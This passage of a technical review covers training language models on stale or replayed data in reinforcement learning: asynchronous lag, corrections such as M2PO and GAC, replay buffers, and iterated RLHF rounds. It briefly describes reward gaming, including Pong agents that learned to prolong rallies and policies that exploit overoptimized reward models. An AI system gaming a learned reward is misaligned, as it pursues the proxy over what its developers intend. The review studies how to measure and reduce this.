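Online DPO, which trains on the better and worse of two new responses, tolerated lag best. It was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount at $N = 64$. PPO and RLOO, a simpler method without a value network, both lost much of their performance at smaller values of $N$. Because online DPO draws two responses per prompt and the others draw one, Noukhovitch and colleagues tried training a model to imitate the better of two responses. This also performed poorly under lag, and they suggest that DPO's robustness may come from contrasting the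 two responses.

A further reason may be that the best policy under the DPO loss doesn't depend on where the pairs came from, if they cover enough responses and the policy is flexible enough. Training on old pairs then still moves the model towards the right policy. PPO's gradient, by contrast, is an average over the current policy's responses, so replacing them with old ones changes its direction.

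The lag here never exceeded 63 updates, so tolerance of moderate lag is little evidence about the effect of much older data. This result seems to conflict with the shuffling experiment by Tang and colleagues, in which training on pairs in the wrong order hurt performance more with a contrastive loss than with imitation. But shuffling mixed responses from an entire run, including some from later policies.

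Larger policies were more robust to stale samples. At 2.8 billion parameters, even the run with $N = 64$ finished close to the best one. Larger reward models did not improve robustness. In school mathematics, as with the 8-billion-parameter chatbot, a lag of one update did not measurably reduce performance. A 1-billion-parameter model solved 52.6 percent of the problems after 129 minutes of asynchronous training, compared with 52.2 percent after 218 minutes of synchronous training. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson et al.) later used a different off-policy loss and reported better speed and performance than online DPO on tasks that included preference tuning.

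### Lag multiplied by learning rate

Lag is measured in updates, but ten small updates may change a policy less than one large one. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies lag and learning rate together.

Let $\theta$ be the current policy's parameters, $\phi$ the behaviour policy's, and $\ell(y;\theta,\phi)$ the clipped objective on a group of responses $y$. The bias from lag is the expected gradient on old responses minus the expected gradient on fresh ones. It splits into two parts:

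$$\delta = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\phi}\big[\nabla_\theta\ell(y;\theta,\phi) - \nabla_\theta\ell(y;\theta,\theta)\big] + \Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\phi}-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\theta}\Big)\big[\nabla_\theta\ell(y;\theta,\theta)\big]$$

The gradient in the second term of each part treats the behaviour policy as fixed. The first part comes from the ratios and the clip, and is at most $L\|\theta-\phi\|$ for some constant $L$ if the gradient changes smoothly with $\phi$. The second part comes from the change in the responses. If every gradient has norm at most $\Gamma$, and the KL divergence between the two response distributions is at most $C\|\theta-\phi\|^2$, then by Pinsker's inequality this part is at most $\Gamma\sqrt{2C}\,\|\theta-\phi\|$.

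After $k$ updates at learning rate $\eta$, the parameters have moved by at most $k\eta U$, where $U$ is the largest size of an update before multiplication by the learning rate. Hence

$$\|\delta\| \;\le\; \big(L+\Gamma\sqrt{2C}\big)\,U\,k\,\eta$$

If the generating copy refreshes every $S$ updates, $k$ rises from 0 to $S-1$ between refreshes and averages $(S-1)/2$, so the average bound is nearly proportional to $S\eta$.

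The bound limits the size of the bias but not its direction, so it cannot by itself predict collapse. Song and colleagues therefore add a simplified model in which the bias reinforces the policy's recent movement and keeps the same direction from one refresh to the next. In this model, training becomes unstable when the product of average lag and learning rate exceeds a threshold.

The test used unmodified GRPO on competition mathematics. The table gives the number of updates before reward collapsed, which was the same for Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters.

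| Updates between refreshes ($S$) | $\eta = 10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $2\times10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

The first scaling law is that the largest stable learning rate is roughly proportional to $1/S$. Doubling the interval $S$ from 8 to 16 halved the largest stable rate in the table, from $2\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-7}$. Doubling it again to 32 should lower that rate to about $5\times10^{-8}$, which was stable, as was $8\times10^{-8}$ in a further test. If progress depends on the sum of the learning rates, 2,000 updates at $10^{-7}$ are needed to match 1,000 at $2\times10^{-7}$. Doubling the interval would then save time only if it made each update more than twice as fast.

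The grid is too coarse to establish the exact law. Going from 8 to 32 cut the stability limit by a factor between 2 and 6.25, which is consistent with the predicted factor of 4.

The second law concerns when an unstable run collapses. In the Llama runs, this happened when the number of updates times the learning rate reached $3.2\times10^{-5}$, whatever the interval. With $S = 32$, halving the rate from $2\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-7}$ only postponed collapse from 160 updates to 320. At $8\times10^{-8}$, the product reached the same value after 400 updates, but the run was still stable after about 1,400. Qwen3-8B, tested only with $S = 16$, collapsed at a product twice as large. The agreement in the table is perfect partly because Song and colleagues rounded the time of each collapse to a refresh of the generating copy.

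Their rule is to run a coarse sweep for each model and training setup, estimate both the stability limit and the budget, and lower the learning rate in proportion as the interval grows. Developers should test the chosen setting for as long as the real run will last, because an unstable run can improve for hundreds of updates before it fails.

### Three corrections for large lag

M2PO, a method by Zheng and colleagues, changes which tokens the update ignores. They stored each batch for 256 updates before training on it once. Unmodified GRPO became less accurate but did not collapse. Without GRPO's clipping, training at first went much better than with unmodified GRPO, sometimes as well as with fresh data, but then collapsed. The old responses therefore still contained useful information that clipping had discarded. Clipping mostly affected tokens the model was uncertain about, including words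 such as "First" and "Thus" that begin a reasoning step.

M2PO computes the average of $(\log\rho_t)^2$ over the tokens in a batch that clipping could affect. If the average exceeds 0.04, it removes the tokens with the largest values until the average is within that limit. Suppose 900 tokens have a log ratio of 0.1 and 100 have a log ratio of 0.3. Ordinary clipping at 20 percent excludes the 100 tokens, whose ratio is 1.35. M2PO keeps all 1,000 because the average is only 0.018. On Qwen2.5-32B, M2PO excluded 0.06 percent of tokens, compared with 1.22 percent for GRPO at the same lag. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 52.6 percent with M2PO, 47.0 percent with GRPO, and 51.6 percent with GRPO on nearly fresh data.

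Gradient Alignment Control (GAC) changes the direction of the update. In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) found that consecutive gradients are almost perpendicular in synchronous training but often point in similar or opposite directions when responses are old. Updates in a similar direction add up, which can make the policy overshoot. GAC measures the cosine between each gradient and the previous one. It leaves the update unchanged if the cosine's absolute value is at most 0.05 and skips the update if it is 0.3 or above. In between, it shrinks only the part of the gradient that lies along the previous one. At a cosine of 0.2, for example, it keeps a quarter of that part.

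With a lag of 16, Qwen3-8B scored 53.7 percent on seven mathematics benchmarks when trained with GAC, 49.8 percent with M2PO and 48.0 percent with unmodified GRPO. Synchronous training reached 53.8 percent. The cosine is less reliable as a warning of collapse. Xu and colleagues saw it spike about 40 updates before reward collapsed in one run with a lag of 8, but Song and colleagues found that near the stability limit it can stay low until collapse has almost begun.

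Group-mass capping, from He and colleagues, uses the ratio for the whole response. For a group of responses to one prompt with average ratio $\bar\rho$, it multiplies every ratio by

$$\alpha = \min\Big\{1,\; \frac{1+\epsilon}{\bar\rho}\Big\}$$

Suppose four responses have ratios of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 6.4, which average 2. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the method multiplies all four by 0.6, which lowers the average to 1.2 and keeps their relative weights the same. TIC-GRPO, an earlier method, would drop the fourth response, even though the current policy is much more likely to give it than the earlier version was.

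The expected ratio is 1, so the average over a large group is usually near 1 and the cap rarely applies. The bias from capping vanishes as the group grows, but the bias from dropping individual responses can remain. According to He et al., larger groups help under lag only while the policies are still close together. Once the policies are several nats apart, most groups contain only tiny ratios, and a few contain enormous ones.

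In their simulation, longer responses arrived later, and the average lag was about 140 to 160 updates. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks over repeated samples. Huang and colleagues' method, VCPO, lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.6% | 28.0% | 36.1% |
| GAC | 21.5% | 28.8% | 35.6% |
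| VCPO | 38.8% | 33.6% | 43.6% |
| TIC-GRPO | 37.8% | 51.8% | 58.0% |
| Group-mass capping | 41.5% | 56.2% | 59.6% |

TIC-GRPO already achieved most of the gain over GRPO, so correcting the whole response seems to matter more than how the method limits the ratios. GAC made almost no difference at these lags, which are far beyond the maximum of 32 that Xu and colleagues tested.

### Why M2PO's results differ

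M2PO matched training on fresh data at a lag of 256 in its own paper but fell well short at a lag of 16 in the GAC paper. The table compares these results with the tests by Li and colleagues. The Llama rows use the seven benchmarks that the first two papers share.

| Experiment | Lag | Synchronous | Asynchronous, uncorrected | M2PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | 256 | 22.7% | 19.7% | 22.5% |
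| Xu and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | 16 | 24.9% | 21.4% | 22.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base | 256 | 53.6% | 46.7% | 55.1% |
| Xu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 16 | 53.8% | 48.0% | 49.8% |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | varies | 41.1% | 36.3% | 38.8% |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B with tools | varies | 45.1% | 29.2% | 39.1% |

On Llama, M2PO scored almost the same in both papers, but the synchronous baseline differed by 2.2 points. That difference alone makes M2PO look like a full correction for lag in one paper and a partial one in the other. In its own paper, M2PO beat synchronous GRPO on five of six models, but those wins are hard to attribute to better handling of lag because synchronous GRPO used the ordinary clip, and a gentler clip might have improved it too.

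The training setups also differed in stability. Unmodified GRPO collapsed at a lag of only 8 in the GAC paper but did not collapse at a lag of 256 in the M2PO paper. Xu and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for every method. At a lag of 16, the product of lag and learning rate is about ten times the level at which the Llama runs of Song and colleagues began to collapse. A lower rate might have stabilized both GRPO and M2PO. The learning rate can't explain the whole difference, though, because the same threshold would require a rate of about $5\times10^{-9}$ at a lag of 256. The threshold must depend heavily on other parts of the setup.

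The two methods also address different failures. M2PO recovers information lost to clipping, and that loss seems to have been the main problem in its own experiments. In the GAC experiments, consecutive gradients became strongly aligned under M2PO as well, and keeping more tokens does not prevent this. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) attributes the damage to a third cause, drift in the later parts of responses with negative advantages.

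In the M2PO paper, Zheng and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best average on the test benchmarks, which may have improved M2PO's results. This hides any later decline, although their training curve for the 32-billion-parameter model shows none. Li and colleagues selected checkpoints the same way, but M2PO still closed only about half of the gap to synchronous training on Qwen3-8B, and three-fifths of it with tools. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) found M2PO to be a strong baseline, 1.4 points behind the paper's own method in the setting with more lag.

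M2PO therefore probably helps in most setups, but it may not match training on fresh data at a lag of 256 in setups other than the original. All the outside tests come from developers of competing methods, who had less reason to tune M2PO than their own methods. A fairer comparison would start every method from the same model and tune the learning rate separately for each method at each lag.

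## Replay buffers and archived responses

In replay, developers deliberately store responses in a buffer and train on them again, so they can decide how old a replayed response may be, how much of each batch to fill with replayed responses, and whether to rescore them first. Lag, by contrast, is a side effect of running generation and training in parallel, and a delayed response usually still trains the policy only once.

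### Rescoring the buffer when the reward model changes

When the reward is learned, the stored scores can go out of date as well as the behaviour. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) addressed this problem in simulated robots. A teacher compares short clips of a robot's movements, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and the robot trains on the reward model's scores. The reward model keeps changing as new comparisons arrive. Earlier work had used on-policy algorithms, which handle a changing reward better but need much more experience.

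PEBBLE instead uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that stores every step the robot takes and replays it many times. SAC trains a second network, the critic, to predict the total future reward of an action. For a stored action $a$ that took the robot from state $s$ to state $s'$, the critic's target is

$$\hat r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')$$

where $\hat r$ is the learned reward, $V(s')$ is the predicted value of the next state, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1.

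Suppose an early reward model scored hopping on one leg at 0.8 per step, and the current one scores it at 0.2. If three-quarters of the stored hopping steps still have the old score, the critic learns from an average reward of 0.65. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a constant reward has a discounted total of 100 times its per-step value, so the critic values endless hopping at 65. Walking, which the current reward model scores at 0.5 per step, is worth 50. The robot therefore keeps hopping, although hopping is worth only 20 under the current reward model.

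Whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE rescores every step in the buffer. This avoids mixing scores from old and new reward models and requires no new labels. The new scores still include any errors made by the current reward model.

Lee and colleagues tested rescoring on a four-legged walking task with 1,400 comparisons and ten runs. A scripted teacher chose the clip with the higher true reward. Rescoring significantly improved performance, and an initial exploration phase without reward improved it further. This is good evidence that outdated scores do harm, but it comes from a single task. A later benchmark, *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), compared PEBBLE with an on-policy method based on PPO, using the same exploration phase for both. PEBBLE did better in most environments, but the two methods differ in too many ways to attribute its advantage to rescoring.

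Rescoring also leaves old behaviour over-represented. PEBBLE draws its training batches at random from the whole buffer, so if the buffer holds 500,000 steps, the latest 10,000 make up 2 percent of an average batch. In principle a critic can still learn the correct values, because the correct target for an action doesn't depend on how often the action appears. But a critic with limited capacity or training time will be most accurate on the policy's old behaviour, because that makes up most of the data.

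### Comparisons of behaviour the policy has abandoned

The buffer also supplies the clips the teacher compares. Many methods choose clips on which several reward models disagree, because labels on those clips should teach the reward model most. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that the chosen clips often show behaviour the current policy no longer produces. In a small navigation task, most lay outside the area the policy was visiting. On three walking and running tasks, the current policy gave the chosen clips a low probability. Such comparisons can make the reward model more accurate on average across all the robot's past behaviour, but do little to improve it on the robot's current behaviour.

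A bound in the same paper shows why the location of the errors matters. Let $\epsilon$ be the reward model's average error on the current policy's actions, and $\alpha$ the critic's average error in predicting the learned reward on those actions. If the policy's distribution over states is stationary, the critic's average error relative to the true reward is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

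With $\gamma = 0.99$, an average reward error of 0.01 can shift the predicted values by 1. The bound does not depend on how accurate the predicted rewards are for behaviour the policy has abandoned.

Hu and colleagues therefore changed PEBBLE in two ways. Their method, QPA, takes clips for comparison only from the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten. It also draws half of each training batch from these trajectories and half from the whole rescored buffer. If the recent trajectories hold 10,000 of the buffer's 500,000 steps, their average share of a batch rises from 2 to 51 percent.

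| Task and number of comparisons | PEBBLE | QPA | SAC with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking, 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah running, 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged running, 1,000 | 410 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid standing, 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |

QPA had the higher average on all nine tasks, but with five runs per task, only the first difference in the table is more than twice its standard error. QPA also cuts each labelled pair of clips into 20 shorter pairs, which accounts for some of the gain. Two further tests support the emphasis on recent behaviour. Restricting PEBBLE's comparisons to recent clips, with no other change, clearly improved its performance on three tasks, and QPA did worse when 20 or 50 percent of its comparisons came from the whole buffer. Changing only the mix of replayed steps helped slightly on some tasks, so choosing what to label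 seems to matter more than choosing what to replay.

### Replaying the original updates

In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model can learn from the complete archive of an earlier run. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics with automatically checked answers, whose rewards do not go out of date. The run lasted 1,000 steps of 4,096 responses each and used MaxRL, a relative of GRPO that gives more weight to hard prompts. They saved every batch with its rewards, then returned to the base model and repeated the updates on the saved batches in the original order.

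Replaying the archived responses would reproduce the original run if every calculation were exactly repeatable, but small numerical differences make the replayed model drift from the original. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose at first and then fell to nearly zero by step 100. With token-level importance weights capped at 2, its accuracy followed the original's until about step 600, then dropped sharply and only partly recovered.

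Sheng and colleagues trace the instability to the baseline, the average reward that the update subtracts from each response's reward. Let $\pi_t$ be the policy that wrote the batch at step $t$ and $\hat\pi_t$ the replayed policy. For a prompt that $\pi_t$ solves with probability $p_t$, the replayed update is

$$g = w_t\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\big[(r(y)-p_t)\,\nabla\log\hat\pi_t(y)\big]$$

where $r(y)$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, and $w_t$ is a weight that depends on the algorithm. Let $\pi_t^+(y) = \pi_t(y)\,r(y)/p_t$ be the distribution of the original policy's correct responses. The part of the update that contains the reward is then

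$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\big[r\,\nabla\log\hat\pi_t\big] = p_t\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t^+}\big[\nabla\log\hat\pi_t\big] = -p_t\,\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_t^+\,\|\,\hat\pi_t)$$

because $\hat\pi_t$ appears in this KL divergence only through $-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t^+}[\log\hat\pi_t]$. The same step turns the baseline part into

$$-p_t\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\big[\nabla\log\hat\pi_t\big] = +p_t\,\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_t\,\|\,\hat\pi_t)$$

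Together, with $\pi_t$ held fixed,

$$g = w_t\,p_t\,\nabla\Big[-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_t^+\,\|\,\hat\pi_t) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_t\,\|\,\hat\pi_t)\Big]$$

Training follows this gradient uphill, so the first term pulls the replayed policy towards the correct responses and the second pushes it away from the policy that generated the data. When the two policies are identical, the second term has zero gradient, so the baseline is harmless in on-policy training. When they differ, the second term can widen the difference.

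The first term also opposes some of this push, so the net effect depends on where in a response the policies differ. Suppose each piece of partly written text $h$ has its own logits for the next token, and the original policy goes on to succeed with probability $V(h)$. Compared with the original update, the replayed one changes the logit of next token $a$ by an extra amount proportional to

$$\big(p_t - V(h)\big)\,\big(\hat\pi_t(a\mid h) - \pi_t(a\mid h)\big)$$

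Suppose 60 percent of responses to a prompt succeed, but only 20 percent succeed after a particular opening. If the original policy gives the next token a probability of 0.5 and the replayed policy gives it 0.6, the extra change is proportional to $0.4\times0.1 = 0.04$, so a token that is already too likely becomes more likely. After an opening with a 90 percent success rate, the extra change is proportional to $-0.03$, and the gap between the two policies shrinks. Errors therefore grow after openings that lower the chance of success. This agrees with *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, which attributes the problem to drift in the later parts of responses with negative advantages.

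At the first token, $V(h)$ equals $p_t$ and the extra change is zero, so this kind of drift should not occur with single-token responses. In an image-classification experiment by Sheng and colleagues, where each response is a single label, replaying the original MaxRL updates gave a final accuracy within 0.6 percentage points of the original run's. This result is consistent with the prediction but only suggestive, because the experiment differed in many other ways, including 1,024 sampled labels per image.

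The calculation also helps explain why importance weights delay the collapse. With exact token-level weights, the baseline term vanishes in expectation. Capping the weights at 2 brings this term back for tokens that have become more than twice as likely. Token-level weights also don't correct the outdated success rates, so either problem could have caused the failure at step 600.

### Imitating the archive

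Maximum likelihood replay, the remedy Sheng and colleagues propose, ignores the rewards and trains the model to imitate every archived response, right or wrong. The loss at step $t$ is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\big[\log\hat\pi(y)\big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_t\,\|\,\hat\pi) + \text{constant}$$

The baseline term increases this same divergence, so imitation corrects the drift. The replayed model also improves without using any rewards, because the policy it imitates improves from batch to batch.

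One imitation update per batch, in the original order, was enough to follow the whole learning curve closely. The table gives the absolute gap from the original run, averaged over checkpoints and several numbers of attempts per problem. For comparison, the last column gives the gap for the untrained base model. Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles, had its own training run.

| Benchmark | Imitated archive | Untrained base model |
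|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.2 points | 5.5 points |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 0.4 points | 4.3 points |
| Knights and Knaves | 0.6 points | 49.0 points |
| AIME25 (competition mathematics) | 1.1 points | 2.5 points |

The result is most convincing for the puzzles, where the original run improved greatly. On AIME25 the original run gained little, so a gap of 1.1 points is less impressive. Imitation also recovered the final performance of runs that used GRPO and RLOO.

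The order of the batches had a large effect, because the model ends up close to the policies that generated the last batches it trained on. Training on the batches in reverse order raised accuracy on MATH-500 from about 57 to 70 percent within 100 updates, since the first batches came from the best policies. Accuracy then fell back to about 57 percent as the model imitated earlier and earlier policies. With a random order, accuracy levelled off below that of the original run.

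This seems to conflict with the shuffling experiment by Tang and colleagues, in which order hardly mattered for an imitation loss. But their loss imitated only the preferred response in each pair, so even old batches pushed the model towards better behaviour. Imitating an old batch without filtering it also trains the model to repeat the old policy's mistakes.

The early batches may be unnecessary if the latest ones matter most. Repeated training on the last batch alone, 0.1 percent of the archive, brought Qwen3-1.7B-Base within one point of the original run's final performance on MATH-500, AIME25 and the puzzles. On school mathematics, a smaller model, SmolLM2-360M, needed more batches to get that close. Its final gap from the original run was 5.2 points with one batch, 3.0 with five and 0.9 with 50.

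Given these results, archived responses are useful for rebuilding a policy or training another model. Imitation alone only trains a model to match the policies that generated the responses. Improving on those policies requires a reward and, in most methods, fresh responses. *RLEP* (2025) restarts training from scratch on a mixture of fresh responses and archived ones from a converged policy.

### Replay during language model training

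Most current replay methods reuse responses within the run that produced them. Three from 2026 show the main design choices.

In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) keep every fresh response in the batch and add half as many replayed ones. They delete responses more than 10 training steps old. The chance of replaying a response is proportional to the square root of the size of its advantage, whether positive or negative. If one of eight responses is correct, it is therefore about 2.6 times as likely to be replayed as any of the wrong ones.

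*ReFlow* (Tian, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses replay mainly to keep processors busy. When fresh responses are scarce, it fills up to half of the batch with randomly chosen replayed ones, each given half the normal weight. *Buffer Matters* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats old prompts and old responses differently. It periodically returns to prompts that the model used to fail, generates new responses with the current policy, and trains on those that show improvement. It reuses old responses only to fill the remaining places in the batch.

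| | Oldest replayed response | Choice of old responses | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoo and colleagues | 10 training steps | Large advantages favoured | 0.60 to 1.66 points over GRPO |
| Tian and colleagues | 1 policy version | Random | 1.07 to 2.06 times the throughput of other systems |
| Wan and colleagues | 3 training steps | Prompts within a set range of success rates | 12.5 percent over GRPO on average |

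All three keep replayed responses very recent. In a single-run test on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Yoo and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 16.6 percent on five mathematics benchmarks when replayed responses could be at most 10 steps old, and 15.3 percent when the limit was 60 steps. GRPO without replay reached 15.8 percent, so replay with the 60-step limit did worse than no replay.

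Each batch also needs a reserved share of fresh responses. When Yoo and colleagues drew whole batches from a pool of fresh and old responses, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 23.5 percent, compared with 26.7 percent without replay. Favoring responses with large advantages mattered less. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, replaying responses at random provided about half of the gain.

The largest gain that Yoo and colleagues report, 1.66 points with a 4-billion-parameter model, is the least certain. Results varied so much between three runs that the gain is only slightly larger than its standard error. The gains of about 0.6 points on two smaller models are better established. Replay also adds training to each step. With equal training computation, replay improved the 4-billion-parameter model by 0.75 points on four contest benchmarks, and a single run with an 8-billion-parameter model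 showed no gain.

Yoo and colleagues acknowledge that their updates are biased in three ways. The replayed responses come from older policies, the sampling favours large advantages without correcting for it, and each advantage keeps its original value. Suppose a stored response was the only correct one in eight attempts at a prompt, and the model now solves that prompt half the time. A new correct response would have an advantage of 1, but the stored one still has 2.65.

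A simplified analysis by Tian and colleagues shows when replay can be worth such a bias. Suppose the gradients from fresh and replayed responses have variances $v_F$ and $v_R$ and independent errors, only the replayed gradient is biased, and its bias is at most $\Delta$. If the replayed gradient has weight $\alpha$ in the update, the expected squared error is at most

$$(1-\alpha)^2 v_F + \alpha^2\big(v_R + \Delta^2\big)$$

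With $v_F = v_R = \Delta^2 = 1$, discarding the replayed half of a batch gives an error of 1, and weighting all responses equally reduces the bound to 0.75. Halving the weight of each replayed response makes $\alpha$ one-third and lowers the bound to 0.67, the minimum in this example. A batch of entirely fresh responses would have an error of 0.5, so replay is worthwhile only if generating the other half fresh would take too long.

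Tian and colleagues found that replaying a fixed share of the previous step's responses, without their other controls, slowed learning. With those controls, training reward per step was about the same as in other systems, and the system reached similar rewards in less wall-clock time. The throughput figures need some caution because they count every token the trainer processes, including replayed ones, and because part of the gain comes from moving processors between generation and training as demand changes.

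### Which results should carry over to learned rewards?

None of these language model replay experiments used a learned reward model, which Yoo and colleagues list as an open question. Of the robotics methods, rescoring should carry over most directly to language models, because the reason for doing it is the same and scoring an existing response takes much less compute than generating a new one. For GRPO, developers would have to rescore the whole group of responses to a prompt, because each response's advantage depends on the others' rewards. Even then, the group's average reward would still reflect the old policy.

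PEBBLE's way of learning from rescored data is further from current practice in language model training. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that off-policy critics, the standard tool for replay in robotics, remain unexplored for language models. Most language model methods instead use policy gradients, which depend more on the policy that generated the responses.

The baseline problem should occur with learned rewards too. The calculation for partly written text works for any numerical reward if $V(h)$ is the expected score after $h$ and $p_t$ is the average score. Adding a constant to every score changes $V(h)$ and $p_t$ by the same amount and leaves the result unchanged. Replaying an RLHF run's updates could therefore fail even with a perfect reward model.

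Imitating an archive needs no rewards, so it should also work on responses from RLHF. But it would also copy any overoptimization. If true quality peaked at step 400 of a 1,000-step run, training on the last batch would reproduce the worse final policy, so developers would do better to stop at the batches from around step 400. Finding that point requires a measure of quality other than the reward model's score.

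Age limits transfer only partly, because they restrict the age of the response but not that of the reward model. Favouring large advantages is the riskiest of these rules to transfer. A large positive advantage marks a rare success when the answer checker is reliable, but with a learned reward it may mark a response that the reward model badly overrates. Replay would then train the policy on that error several times, and rescoring with the same reward model would not expose it. A useful test would compare random and prioritised replay at the same volume, using a gold reward model to measure true quality throughout training.

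## Collecting new comparisons in rounds

The most direct remedy for a stale reward model is to label responses from the current policy, rather than reuse existing comparisons and responses as reweighting and replay do. In each round of iterated RLHF, the latest policy generates new pairs of responses, evaluators compare them, and developers refit the reward model and train the policy against it again.

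### From Atari games to weekly batches

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using comparisons between video clips one or two seconds long. They normally collected comparisons throughout training. When they collected them only at the start, the agents did badly, because the reward model captured only part of the true reward and the agents' behaviour kept changing. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so rallies became extremely long and repeated the same sequence of moves.

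Their schedule still placed many labels early in training. The rate of new comparisons fell in inverse proportion to training time, so each doubling of that time added roughly the same number of labels. The agents had a usable reward model from the start, and some labels remained for behaviour that appeared later.

Anthropic applied the idea to language models on a roughly weekly schedule. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) reports that the reward models were least reliable at high scores, where they had little data. The researchers therefore used their best policies to generate responses for the next batch of comparisons, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and retrained the reward models and policies. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, they collected responses from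 a mix of checkpoints.

In a controlled test, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with 52 billion parameters each. They trained the first against a reward model fitted to 44,000 comparisons from their early models. They trained the second against a reward model fitted to the same number of comparisons, split evenly among the early models, best-of-n sampling, and policies from earlier rounds of RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, and the gain did not come from more data because the two sets of comparisons were the same size. However, the prompts for reinforcement learning also differed, because they came from the comparisons.

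Meta also collected more than a million comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models, in weekly batches. *Llama 2* (2023) warns that a reward model can quickly become less accurate when it has not seen the latest policy's responses, so Meta's developers gathered new comparisons before each new round of training. They also kept public comparisons of responses from other sources and saw no harm from them.

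Discarding old responses did cause trouble when Meta's developers fine-tuned the policy. They trained each version only on the highest-scoring responses from the previous one, and the third version became worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. *Llama 2* reports that adding the best responses from all earlier versions fixed this, but gives no figures for the improvement.

### Four rounds with a simulated evaluator

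None of these projects systematically tested how to design the rounds, but Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) did so with small models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the gold reward model that provided the labels had 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a new reward model on the gold model's choices. They then trained the policy with PPO for 6,000 steps under a very weak KL penalty. They ran most settings with eight random seeds.

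Wolf and colleagues varied the comparisons used to fit the reward model, the way they combined reward models from different rounds, and the policy each round started from.

| Choice | Options | Result by the fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | All rounds pooled (4,000 pairs) | Best |
| | Newest round only (1,000 pairs) | Well above the first round, below pooling |
| | Equal sample from every round (1,000 pairs) | About the same as the newest round only |
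| Reward function | Newest reward model | Below pooling |
| | Average or lowest score of all reward models | Close to pooling, but only with 160 million parameters |
| | One model with averaged parameters | Similar to the newest reward model |
| Starting policy | SFT policy | Most robust |
| | Average of the last round's starting and final parameters | Improved steadily, but some runs never recovered |
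| | Latest policy | Stayed overoptimized |

Iteration clearly reduced overoptimization. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the SFT policy. In the fourth round, it stayed positive at these distances with all three choices of data, as long as the policy restarted from SFT. Pooling outperformed the other two choices most clearly between 50 and 200 nats.

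Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues also rescaled the proxy and gold scores to the same mean and variance and compared their full distributions. In every round the two distributions moved apart again at large KL divergences, so the average scores alone made the reward model look better than it was.

### What an older comparison is worth

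In the fourth round, the equal sample contained about 250 pairs from each round, yet it worked about as well as 1,000 pairs from the newest round. Replacing three-quarters of the newest pairs with older ones therefore did little measurable harm to performance. Discarding the other 3,000 pairs did more harm, since pooling all 4,000 beat both smaller datasets.

Staleness can still be harmful. The first round also used 1,000 pairs, all from the SFT policy, and its reward model failed badly at large divergences. The equal sample, which was the same size but included pairs from trained policies, prevented the collapse. A moderate share of newer comparisons seems to provide most of the benefit.

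Restarting from SFT also makes the older pairs less stale than their age suggests. At the start of the fourth round, the policy is the SFT policy again, so the oldest comparisons are exactly on-policy. As training continues, the policy may become similar to the trained policies from earlier rounds. A mixture of old and new pairs can cover all of these stages, while the newest pairs cover mainly the last ones. If each round instead continued training the latest policy, the oldest comparisons might be much less useful.

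The small datasets probably also favoured pooling, since each round's 1,000 comparisons fell below the threshold of about 2,000 that Gao and colleagues found. With 100,000 comparisons per round, quadrupling the dataset would probably matter less, and the age of the pairs might matter more. The setting with only the newest pairs also had four runs instead of eight, so a modest difference from the equal sample could have gone unnoticed. A further control with 4,000 pairs from the SFT policy would separate the benefit of pooling from the benefit of more data.

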